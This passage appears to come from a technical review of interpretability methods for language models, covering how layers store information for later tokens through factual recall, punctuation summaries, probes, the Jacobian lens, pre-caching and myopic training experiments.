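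*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that matching on a single word accounts for less than 2% of attention on prose. Relative to what each head normally gives at that distance, a token that follows a two-word match gets more than twice as much attention as one that follows a one-word match, and a token that follows a three-word match gets even more. A patch that changes the record of only one preceding word may therefore leave much of the match in place. The study removed no heads, so it doesn't measure how much predictions depend on this attention.

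### Factual recall: attributes stored at the end of a name

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must combine the company's name with the question about its owner. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly.

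The first experiment blocked the last token's attention to the subject, here "Beats Music", in a sliding window of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. This cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which carry the question about the owner, cut it by 35–45% in lower layers. So the last token seems to receive the question first, then use it to get the answer from the subject.

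To find out what the lower layers had put at the last subject token, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, after removing common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel" and "Avenger". Zeroing the output of ten successive early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they did the same to attention.

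Geva and colleagues tested whether the last token uses this enrichment by decoding what each attention block added at that token. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 examples, the top decoded token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, which they call an *extraction*. The rate fell to 37.7% when they blocked attention to the last subject token alone, and to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the whole subject.

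They then took the subject tokens' vectors from layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 and used them as the input to attention in all the layers above. This amounts to stopping the subject tokens early, as in the cutoff tests, while the rest of the prompt proceeds normally. Extraction fell by up to 50%. Doing the same at other tokens had less effect, so the vectors at those tokens were ready for use at an earlier layer.

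The early layers don't contribute equally, and the first layer made a large difference at every kind of position. For non-subject tokens, extraction rose from 0.05 with the raw embeddings to 0.59 with the vectors after one layer. The heads that fetch the answer also contain some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, a head's own weights mapped the subject to the answer. In such cases, a layer could help by making clear who or what the subject is, without writing the answer.

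A lens at the subject token does react in this case, but its readings fill up with words related to the company, while the next token is "is". The layers would therefore score low on a measure of progress towards the final prediction. The answer is also hard to spot, because its average rank in the subject's lens readings was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 at the layers where extraction happened. Someone checking only the top few tokens would conclude that the subject's vector didn't contain the answer.

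In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, some older and some more recent. They added noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored the normal output of one block at a time. GPT and Llama models recovered most from restoring early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token, as expected from the earlier work. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, restoring early attention blocks helped more.

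That difference is less certain than it looks. In a second test, Choe and colleagues tried to cut off the same attention blocks, and the recovery hardly shrank. But a third test, which zeroed five layers in a row, again pointed to attention. The DeepSeek model they feature is also a retrained version of Qwen, so it isn't an independent case. Still, whether attention or the feed-forward block does the enrichment matters little when judging a whole layer.

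The final fetching step also appears in models without ordinary attention. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapted the blocking test to two Mamba models, which are recurrent. Cutting the flow of information from the subject to the last token in fairly late layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer, as it did in GPT-2.

### Sentiment: a summary at the comma

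In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models store the sentiment of a phrase in the vectors at commas and full stops and use it later, even though these tokens have little meaning of their own. They call this the summarization motif.

The experiment on GPT-2 Small used short film reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Two heads in the eighth of the 12 layers collected the review's sentiment at the word "movie". Heads in higher layers at the last token then read the sentiment from "movie", as well as from the original adjective and verb.

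To study punctuation, Tigges and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B and stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The two are invited to a gala, and the model has to say how one of them feels. The researchers patched in values from a version with the preferences swapped. They froze the attention patterns so that the model would use the patched values as it used the originals. Otherwise, attention might have moved away from the commas.

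| Patched values | Change in the logit difference between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma, with the comma held at its original value | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

In the second row, the comma has to stay fixed because the patched words could otherwise have changed it too, and the result would have combined both routes. The last two effects add up to the first, partly because freezing the attention weights makes each head's output a simple weighted sum of its values.

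In another version of the stories, each preference ended with a full stop, and unrelated sentences about things like hats followed it. Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Unrelated tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

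With no extra text, the full stops had less than a third of the effect of the phrases, but with 22 extra tokens they had 15% more effect than the phrases. Being closer to the answer can't explain this alone, because each full stop comes right after its phrase. The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops became more important or the phrases less, and 22 tokens is a short distance for current models. Still, a test on short prompts could miss much of what a layer writes at punctuation.

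Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. They had found a single direction in the residual stream that tracks sentiment. Removing it from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Removing it from the commas alone reduced accuracy to 82% and the logit difference by 18%. The commas therefore account for almost half of the effect on accuracy and about a quarter of the effect on the logit difference. Removing random directions from all tokens changed either measure by less than 1%.

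A lens at the comma would probably show little of this, because words like "and" or "but" are likely there whether the phrase is positive or negative. A lens at "movie" in GPT-2's prompts would probably also show little, because the next word is "is" either way. A person's preference may still affect the next few words somewhat, so it is unclear whether the model stores it specifically for use at later tokens.

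More recent results depend on the model and the test. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about a short list of facts and rules. They zeroed the vectors at all full stops and question marks, and separately zeroed those at all other tokens. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

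Some of that isn't storage for later tokens. The question mark ends the prompt, so the model probably forms its answer there and needs that vector in the upper layers. Chauhan and colleagues ran a better test, replacing only the first full stop's vector with one from another prompt and asking about the other prompt's fact. DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other prompt's fact about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had hardly any effect in Gemma.

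*LLM-Microscope* (2025) deleted punctuation and common function words from prompts, and several models did worse on a knowledge test and a long-text test. This is weaker evidence because deleting tokens also makes the text harder to understand.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from only the vector of the full stop that ends it. They tested seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 14B. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network got every word right at every layer they tried. For more complex sentences, it usually reproduced more than half of them exactly.

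McCoy and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models use the information. The separate network could reconstruct sentences even from the last layer, whose output no later token in a given text can read. Finding out which layers' versions of the sentence matter still requires patching or blocking.

### How blocking attention can mislead

Information can also reach the last token through a token in between. If an adjective's sentiment has already been copied to the comma, the last token can still get it there when it is blocked from attending to the adjective. The prediction may then barely change, even though it depends on what a layer wrote at the adjective. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they blocked attention in several layers at once. Blocking more layers helps only with copies made in those layers, and only if the tokens that do the copying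 are also blocked from attending to the adjective.

It therefore helps to run the test twice, first blocking attention to position $j$ from the measured token alone, then from every later position. If only the second block removes the effect of a patch, the information travels through other tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses a similar design to study models misled by irrelevant images. In layers 9 to 17, it blocks attention to those images either from all kinds of tokens or only from text tokens, and checks whether both blocks correct the same individual answers.

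There is also an exact check for bugs. Suppose the patch changes only layer $l$'s output at $j$, and all later positions are blocked from attending to $j$ in every layer above $l$. The patch then can't affect any later position, so any effect that remains there is a bug.

The other problem comes from the softmax. Attention weights must still sum to one after a block, so the weight that $j$ had goes to the remaining tokens. If $o$ is a head's normal weighted sum of values, blocking $j$ turns it into

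$$\tilde o = \frac{o - \alpha_j v_j}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

The numerator removes what the head read at $j$, and the denominator scales up everything else. The increase can be very large when $j$ is an attention sink. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a first token whose value is close to zero, blocking that token multiplies the rest of the head's output by ten. The prediction may then get much worse even though the token contained no information about the text.

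One remedy is to leave the attention weights alone and replace the value at $j$ with its average over many texts. Another is to block a different token that receives about as much attention but shouldn't matter, and see whether that does similar harm. Setting both the key and the value to zero, as in the language-switching experiment, is somewhere between blocking the token and replacing only its value. A zero key gives a score of zero, which still gets some weight after the softmax, so the other tokens' weights change by an amount that depends on their scores.

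Some models don't have this problem because they replace the softmax with a function, such as the sigmoid, that is applied to each score separately. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes such designs. Blocking one token in these models leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged.

Comparing patched and unpatched runs with the same attention blocked also reduces the problem, since the extra weight on other tokens is present in both. But blocking attention can damage a head so badly that the patched information would have no effect on it through any route. A reverse test guards against this by leaving all attention open, letting the patch affect only the keys or values on the suspected route, and checking that the later prediction still changes.

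## Reading out what a layer has stored for later tokens

Patching a layer's output works only if the two prompts differ in the information the layer writes, so it helps to have a good guess at what that information is. The logit lens and the tuned lens help only with information about the next token. Other readouts test the layer's output vector for a property chosen in advance, use it to predict tokens further ahead, or identify words it makes more likely at any later point.

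### Probes for a named property

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a chosen property from the vector at one position. For the story about hot or cold soup, we would collect the vectors at a full stop in several hundred such stories, fit a regression that predicts the soup's temperature, and score it on new stories. To examine a single layer, we would fit one probe to the vectors that enter it and another to the vectors that leave it. If the second probe does clearly better, the layer has made the property easier to read at that position.

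A probe trained on vectors with thousands of entries can memorise its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. If the same kind of probe learns those labels nearly as well as the real property, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the model.

A probe can pass this check and still find information that the model doesn't use. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. In most layers, linear probes on the tokens for the animals explained more than 99% of the variance in the count. The model answered correctly only 13.7% of the time when it had to choose among nine digits (guessing would give 11%) and 7.2% of the time when it wrote freely.

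The directions that encoded the count were almost at right angles to the digits' unembedding vectors. Retraining only those nine vectors raised accuracy on the nine-way choice to 60.7% but lowered accuracy in free writing to 0%. Training a small change to the query and value weights brought accuracy in free writing to 83.1%. Garcia concludes that the model had the count but failed to route it to the answer, although the training may also have taught the model a new way to count. In such a model, a layer could make the count easier to decode at the animal tokens without affecting the answer.

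Another problem with the probe scores is that Garcia averaged the vectors of all the animal tokens before applying the probe. Suppose each token stores only its own place in the sequence, so that the first cat stores 1, the second 2, and so on. The average of the numbers from 1 to $n$ is $(n+1)/2$, so the probe can recover the total from the average even though only the last cat token stores it. The probe also explained 97.7% of the variance at the lowest layer Garcia measured, so a high score at layer 20 is not evidence that layer 20 contributed anything.

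### Decoding tokens further ahead

An early alternative was to decode later tokens directly. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use a single vector to predict what GPT-J would write several tokens ahead. They trained linear models much like the tuned lens, but with GPT-J's prediction at a later position as the target.

Pal and colleagues' best method moved the vector into another prompt. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the vector at "in", inserted it at the same layer at the end of an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. They trained that prompt, a sequence of ten vectors, to bring out what the inserted vector contained.

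The method worked best at layer 14 of 28. In the middle layers, it predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only statistics of adjacent tokens. The next token, by contrast, is easiest to decode at the last layer, where the unembedding gives the model's exact prediction. Accuracy on later tokens declines above the middle layers partly because fewer layers remain in which later positions can use the transplanted vector.

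The accuracy overstates how much can be predicted from the vector alone. The method also received "New" when it predicted "York", so the adjacent-token baseline matters. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. For the token after that, accuracy ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

To apply this to one layer, one could train two linear models to predict the token at $t+2$, one from the vectors before the layer and one from the vectors after it, giving both the token at $t+1$. If the second model predicted better, that would show that the layer added linearly readable information about the later token beyond what the token at $t+1$ already reveals. It would not show whether the transformer computed that information for later use.

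### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector at one position would change the model's final vectors at that position and all later ones. It doesn't require choosing a property or a distance in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

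The effect on one final vector is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ gives the change in coordinate $a$ of the final vector per unit change in coordinate $b$ of the earlier one. The lens averages these matrices over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^L}{\partial h_t^l}\right]$$

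It then uses $J_l$ in place of all the higher layers:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_t^l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l\, h_t^l)$$

A softmax turns the result into a distribution over tokens. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. No part of the fit rewards matching the model's next-token prediction. The averaging is meant to keep what a direction generally leads the model to say and remove what it does in one particular text. (For Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the vector just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.)

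The released code differs slightly from the formula. It sums over target positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions because they act as attention sinks (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). It also leaves out the final position (Wang and Reid, 2026, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*). This leaves 111 positions in a 128-token prompt, which form 6,216 pairs of a source and a target. The source and target are the same position in only 111 of those pairs, or 1.8%, but these pairs can still matter a lot because a change passes straight up the residual stream at its own position.

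In the middle layers, the lens often shows words that are neither in the prompt nor about to come next. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ without writing out the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings included "nine", then "seven" in higher layers, and finally the next piece of the word. A tuned lens would be unlikely to show the arithmetic, since the arithmetic doesn't help predict the rest of "crookedly".

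Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out an unstated intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of them, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The logit lens did better than the tuned lens, and Gurnee and colleagues still consider it very useful in practice.

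The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so it shouldn't replace the other two for that purpose. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers of a small model. That comparison seems to test mostly next-token prediction, but it also suggests that results from Claude may not carry over to small models.

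In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. This is a serious gap for judging layers, because skipping a layer at earlier tokens usually affected later tokens most when the layer was in the first half of the model. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that the lens misses content in these early layers. They also found a change at about the same depth without using the lens. When they blended the embeddings of two country names, the vector varied smoothly with the mixture in early layers, but from about 38% of the way up it settled on one country or the other. This suggests that the model commits to an interpretation at that depth, which is compatible with lower layers doing a lot of work for later tokens.

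Newer versions are designed to reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives pass back through the network and reports clearer early readings. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, makes a similar change. It also sorts each layer's vectors into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and combines the averages using weights fitted to reveal known intermediate steps. Those weights favour the kinds of content in the fitting tasks, so the J++-lens may be less suited to finding unanticipated work.

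### Why the standard lens doesn't isolate later-token work

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe a present-only version of the lens, which uses only $t' = t$, and a later-only version, which uses only $t' > t$. They found the recipes they compared fairly consistent, and they say their qualitative results are robust to leaving out future effects. A word can therefore appear in the standard lens because of the vector's effect at its own position.

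In the three-coordinate model above, for example, a layer changes the vector at the earlier token from $(2, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 3)$. The table gives the logit of A minus the logit of B under each lens, leaving out normalisation and summing over target positions.

| What uses the third coordinate | Standard lens, before and after the write | Present-only | Later-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
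| A higher layer at the same token | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A head at the later token | 2, 5 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Unlike the logit lens, the standard Jacobian lens shows that something uses the write. But it gives the same readings whether the write is used at the same token or a later one. Only the split versions distinguish the two cases.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tried this split on Qwen3-8B. It counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens. It also counted how many consecutive layers, ending at the last layer, had the correct next token ranked first.

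| Lens | Layers with the correct next token | Concept score, average of six tasks | Two-step questions | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 | 12.82 |
| Present-only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 | 12.75 |
| Later-only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 | 6.24 |

The later-only lens kept the full concept score on two-step questions but lost half of it on order of operations. Both versions found intermediate concepts, and the later-only lens still predicted the next token to some extent. One likely reason is that a direction that makes the model more likely to output "Mars" later often makes it more likely to output "Mars" now. Yan and colleagues had expected a cleaner separation and describe the work as unfinished.

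They also measured the Jacobian's size for each pair of positions. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total, and a position's effect on itself was especially prominent in the upper layers. This fits the finding that skipping upper layers at earlier tokens usually has little effect on later tokens. Using only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average concept score to 22.14.

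In recurrent models, the information that passes to later tokens is easier to examine separately. Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Mamba models, in which each layer carries a state forward from token to token. In Mamba-2, the lens on this state recovered intermediate concepts better than the lens on the residual stream in all six task families. On order of operations, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream lens 0.460, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Reid also fitted a version that leaves out the route through the same layer's future states, but higher layers can still carry the effect to later tokens, so it isn't a present-only lens.

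### A proposal for comparing the two effects of one layer

Yan and colleagues compared whole lenses rather than individual layers. The following way of judging a single layer is a proposal, not an established test. Define one average Jacobian for the layer's own position and another for all later ones:

$$J_l^{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t^L}{\partial h_t^l}\right], \qquad J_l^{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' > t} \frac{\partial h_{t'}^L}{\partial h_t^l}\right]$$

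The next step is to apply both to what the layer adds, $\Delta_t^l$, and compare the sizes of $W_U J_l^{\text{now}} \Delta_t^l$ and $W_U J_l^{\text{later}} \Delta_t^l$. If the first is small and the second is large, the layer is a good candidate for the skipping test.

The comparison has to come before the final normalisation, because normalising scales even a tiny output up to the usual size. In the upper layers, $J_l^{\text{later}}$ may be tiny, so the lens could show clear words for an effect that hardly exists. At the last layer, with the final vector as the target, $J_l^{\text{now}}$ must be the identity and $J_l^{\text{later}}$ must be zero, so checking these values is a simple way to find bugs. The later effect also grows with the number of tokens that follow, so it is best to report it by distance between tokens.

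Averaging Jacobians can hide later-token work. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse a version that averages only over later positions. They show that the strength of a direction $v$ in the lens is a product of three factors:

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next, and $\rho_c$ measures how steady it is across texts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. If an effect alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from one later token to the next, its average size is 1 but the lens gives it a strength of zero.

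Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences with three hidden states on a ring. One state stayed put, another moved a quarter turn per token, and the third moved half a turn. The lens ranked them in that order in almost every run. They also propose variants of the lens that pick out effects alternating at a chosen rate, but have so far tested the theory only on toy tasks.

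The record that a previous-token head writes for induction would probably also score low. It matters only if the preceding word comes up again, and the word it then makes more likely differs from text to text. A safer way to judge a layer is to compute the effect of $\Delta_t^l$ separately in each text and at each later position, then average the sizes. This takes one forward pass that carries derivatives along with the ordinary values, and requires no fitted lens.

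As with the estimates behind POP, derivatives describe tiny changes and can miss the effect of removing a whole write. Suppose a head's attention is split between two tokens, and a layer's write raises one token's score from equal to the other's to 7 higher. That token gets 99.9% of the attention. Removing the write would reduce this to 50%, but the derivative predicts a drop of only about 0.6 percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a version that holds attention patterns fixed, which would miss this effect entirely.

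### Pairing a readout with a causal test

A probe is most useful for choosing the prompts for a patch. If the soup's temperature can be decoded with a probe from the vector after a layer but not from the vector before it, a natural next step is to swap that layer's output between a hot-soup story and a cold-soup story. Methods like Future Lens can help in choosing how many tokens ahead to measure the effect.

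The Jacobian lens can also supply a direction along which to change a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens's direction for "lightning" at the user's tokens, the model reported lightning at the point in its reply where it named the thought, but not earlier. So later tokens can read a direction added at earlier tokens and use it at the appropriate point in the reply.

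That experiment added something to the vectors, so it doesn't show that any layer normally writes what was added. You can test a particular layer by removing the direction from that layer's output at one position, leaving the rest of the output alone, and measuring the later predictions.

The causal test is still worth running when the readout is empty. For example, the Jacobian lens's usual fit leaves out the first 16 positions, so the lens is poorly suited to detecting a layer that builds the attention sink, even though later predictions depend on that layer.

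## Telling work done for later tokens from a by-product

If altering a layer at one token changes the predictions at later tokens, those predictions depend on something the layer wrote. But the model may also use that information for its current prediction, in which case the effect on later tokens could be a by-product. This distinction doesn't matter for deciding whether to remove the layer, because later predictions get worse either way. It does matter when reading a lens, because a lens is much more likely to miss information that only later predictions use.

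Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes a feature at a token because later tokens will need it, even if the feature doesn't help the current prediction. *Breadcrumbs* are features the model computes for the current prediction that also happen to help later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added *circuit sharing*, in which a feature appears at a token only because the model uses the same weights at every position, and those weights compute the feature at positions where it is useful.

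### How the loss at one token shapes the work at another

In training, the model predicts every next token in a text. The loss at position $j$ is $\ell_j = -\ln p_j(x_{j+1})$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the total. Every position uses the same weights, but it helps to imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The gradient then splits into two kinds of terms:

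$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{j > i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j \Big)$$

The first term inside the brackets describes how to change the computation at $i$ to improve the prediction at $i$. The second describes how to change the same computation to improve later predictions, which it can affect only through attention. This second term encourages pre-caching. *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024) illustrates it with the change in the loss at $j$ when the model is run with slightly different weights at position $i$ alone.

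A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but the more numerous terms don't necessarily contribute more to the gradient. In training checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient from current predictions was consistently larger than that from later ones.

Training then sums the terms from all positions and updates the shared weights once. An update that improves the prediction at position 50 therefore also changes what the model computes at position 3, whether or not the change helps there.

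### Splitting the gradient for one vector

Rofin and colleagues split the gradient around a single vector, $h_i^l$, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. They compute the gradient twice, once normally and once treating $h_i^l$ as a constant, so that no training signal passes through it. Write $\ell_j^{\text{stop}}$ for the loss in the second case. The three parts are:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\text{stop}}$$

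$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j > i} \big( \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{stop}} \big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{stop}}$$

The full gradient is the sum of three parts: direct, pre-cached and shared. The direct and pre-cached parts both pass through $h_i^l$, but the direct part comes from the current prediction and the pre-cached part from later ones. The shared part is everything else.

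A model with one weight and two positions illustrates the split. At each position, the model writes $\theta x_i$ into the residual stream. The prediction at the first position doesn't use the write made there, while the prediction at the second uses the sum of both writes, $\theta x_1 + \theta x_2$. Let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and suppose the loss at the second position falls by 1 for each unit the sum rises. The gradient is then $-5$. For the write at the first position, the direct part is 0, the pre-cached part is $-2$ and the shared part is $-3$. Without the pre-cached part, training would still change $\theta$ and therefore what the model writes at the first position.

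The shared part can include signal that trains the model to prepare for later tokens. Suppose layer 2 writes something at position $i$ and a later token reads it through layer 3's keys. The training signal from that read never passes through $h_i^5$, so an analysis of layer 5 counts it as shared. The shared part also includes any pre-caching signal that reaches the same weights at other positions.

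The term "breadcrumbs" describes both how a feature arose and how later tokens use it, so breadcrumbs aren't one of the three parts. The table shows how the explanations differ.

| Explanation | Training signal that can produce the feature | Does the current prediction use it? | Do later predictions use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadcrumbs | Loss at the same position | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-caching | Loss at later positions, through attention | Not necessarily | Yes |
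| Circuit sharing | Loss at other positions where the same weights compute it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

If a feature affects later predictions but not the current one, it isn't a breadcrumb at that token. It could still have arisen through circuit sharing, with the model then learning to use it at later tokens.

### Training a model without signal from later tokens

One way to find out how much a model relies on pre-caching is to train a second model that can't learn it. *Myopic training* blocks the gradient from each loss to the computation at earlier tokens. The model still attends to those tokens when it makes a prediction, but training treats what it finds there as fixed. Wu and colleagues define the resulting weights $\tilde\theta$ as the best ones for current predictions, given a past computed with those same weights:

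$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The minimisation varies only the last argument, the weights at the position making the prediction. The *myopia gap* is the myopic model's loss minus that of a normally trained one. If the gap is small, features computed for current predictions are nearly enough for later ones too, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. A large gap suggests pre-caching. Circuit sharing remains possible in both models.

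To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues built a task that rewards it. The input is a sequence of 64 random numbers $x_n$, each with a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten numbers before it when the switch is on. The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is therefore useful only for the next ten outputs, not for the output at $n$.

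A two-layer transformer could approach this in two ways:

1. **Pre-caching.** At every position, the first layer computes the sine of the current number. The second layer reads the last ten sines and adds them up.
2. **Brute force.** The first layer does nothing. The second layer reads the ten raw numbers and has to compute all the sines and their sum in a single step.

The second method is much harder for one feed-forward block, because the block has to approximate a function of ten inputs instead of one. The table gives each trained model's error as a Huber loss divided by $p$. Huber loss penalises large errors less heavily than squared error does. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

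| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than outputting zero. In the normally trained ones, linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, but found the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. This matches the pre-caching method. The probes can't have computed the sine themselves, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation.

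At $p = 0.01$, the model learned to compute each sine even though, in about 90% of cases ($0.99^{10}$), none of the next ten outputs needs it. Longer training probably wouldn't have helped the myopic models. *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* quotes a reply from one of the researchers, who said that the myopic models' loss stayed at its initial level for the whole run, while the normal model's was near zero for most of it.

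Wu and colleagues found a less extreme result when they trained models with the GPT-2 Small design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the normal model got 99% right and the myopic one 26%, but both were almost perfect when either number had at most two digits. Padding the numbers with zeros helped the normal model and hurt the myopic one. At a padding zero, the next token is often another zero, so the current prediction needs almost no computation and the model can use the layers there to prepare for later tokens, which myopic training doesn't reward.

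### A small gap in ordinary text

On natural language, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from a web-search dataset. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 nats with normal training, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit. Evidently, the model computed most of what later tokens needed even without being trained to compute it for them.

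On a long sample from books, the myopic model did better than the normal one at the start of each sequence but fell behind as the text went on. This is expected if the normal model uses some of its capacity for later tokens, because the first few predictions can use little earlier computation.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap changes with scale by continuing to train Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each in a normal and a myopic version, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small language models but becomes significant in larger ones.

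The Pythia experiment is less direct than the one on GPT-2, since every model started from a checkpoint that had already been trained normally. Pre-cached features were presumably already present, so the gap partly measures how much myopic training weakened them. The larger models also trained in smaller batches, so the largest took eight times as many steps as the smallest, though at a lower learning rate. The 64-token texts are also too short to test whether a model stores anything for use hundreds of tokens later.

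### What preparation costs the current prediction

The gap could be small even when there is a lot of pre-caching. Myopic training lets the model devote its whole computation to the current prediction, but it also deprives later predictions of anything prepared for them. The gap is the net result of these opposite effects, which could nearly cancel even if both are large.

Wu and colleagues measured the first effect separately in GPT-2. They trained a new model whose attention took the vectors for earlier tokens from the normal model, which was already trained. The new model could use everything the normal model had prepared for later tokens without having to prepare anything itself. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 nats below the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

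Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, looked for the same conflict by changing the architecture. They added an extra token after every token of the text and had the model make its predictions there. Later tokens can always attend to the original tokens, but they can attend to an extra token only while it is among the most recent 64. The original token can therefore specialise in storing information and the extra one in predicting. This change lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in a 53-million-parameter model and by 0.068 in a 1.68-billion-parameter one.

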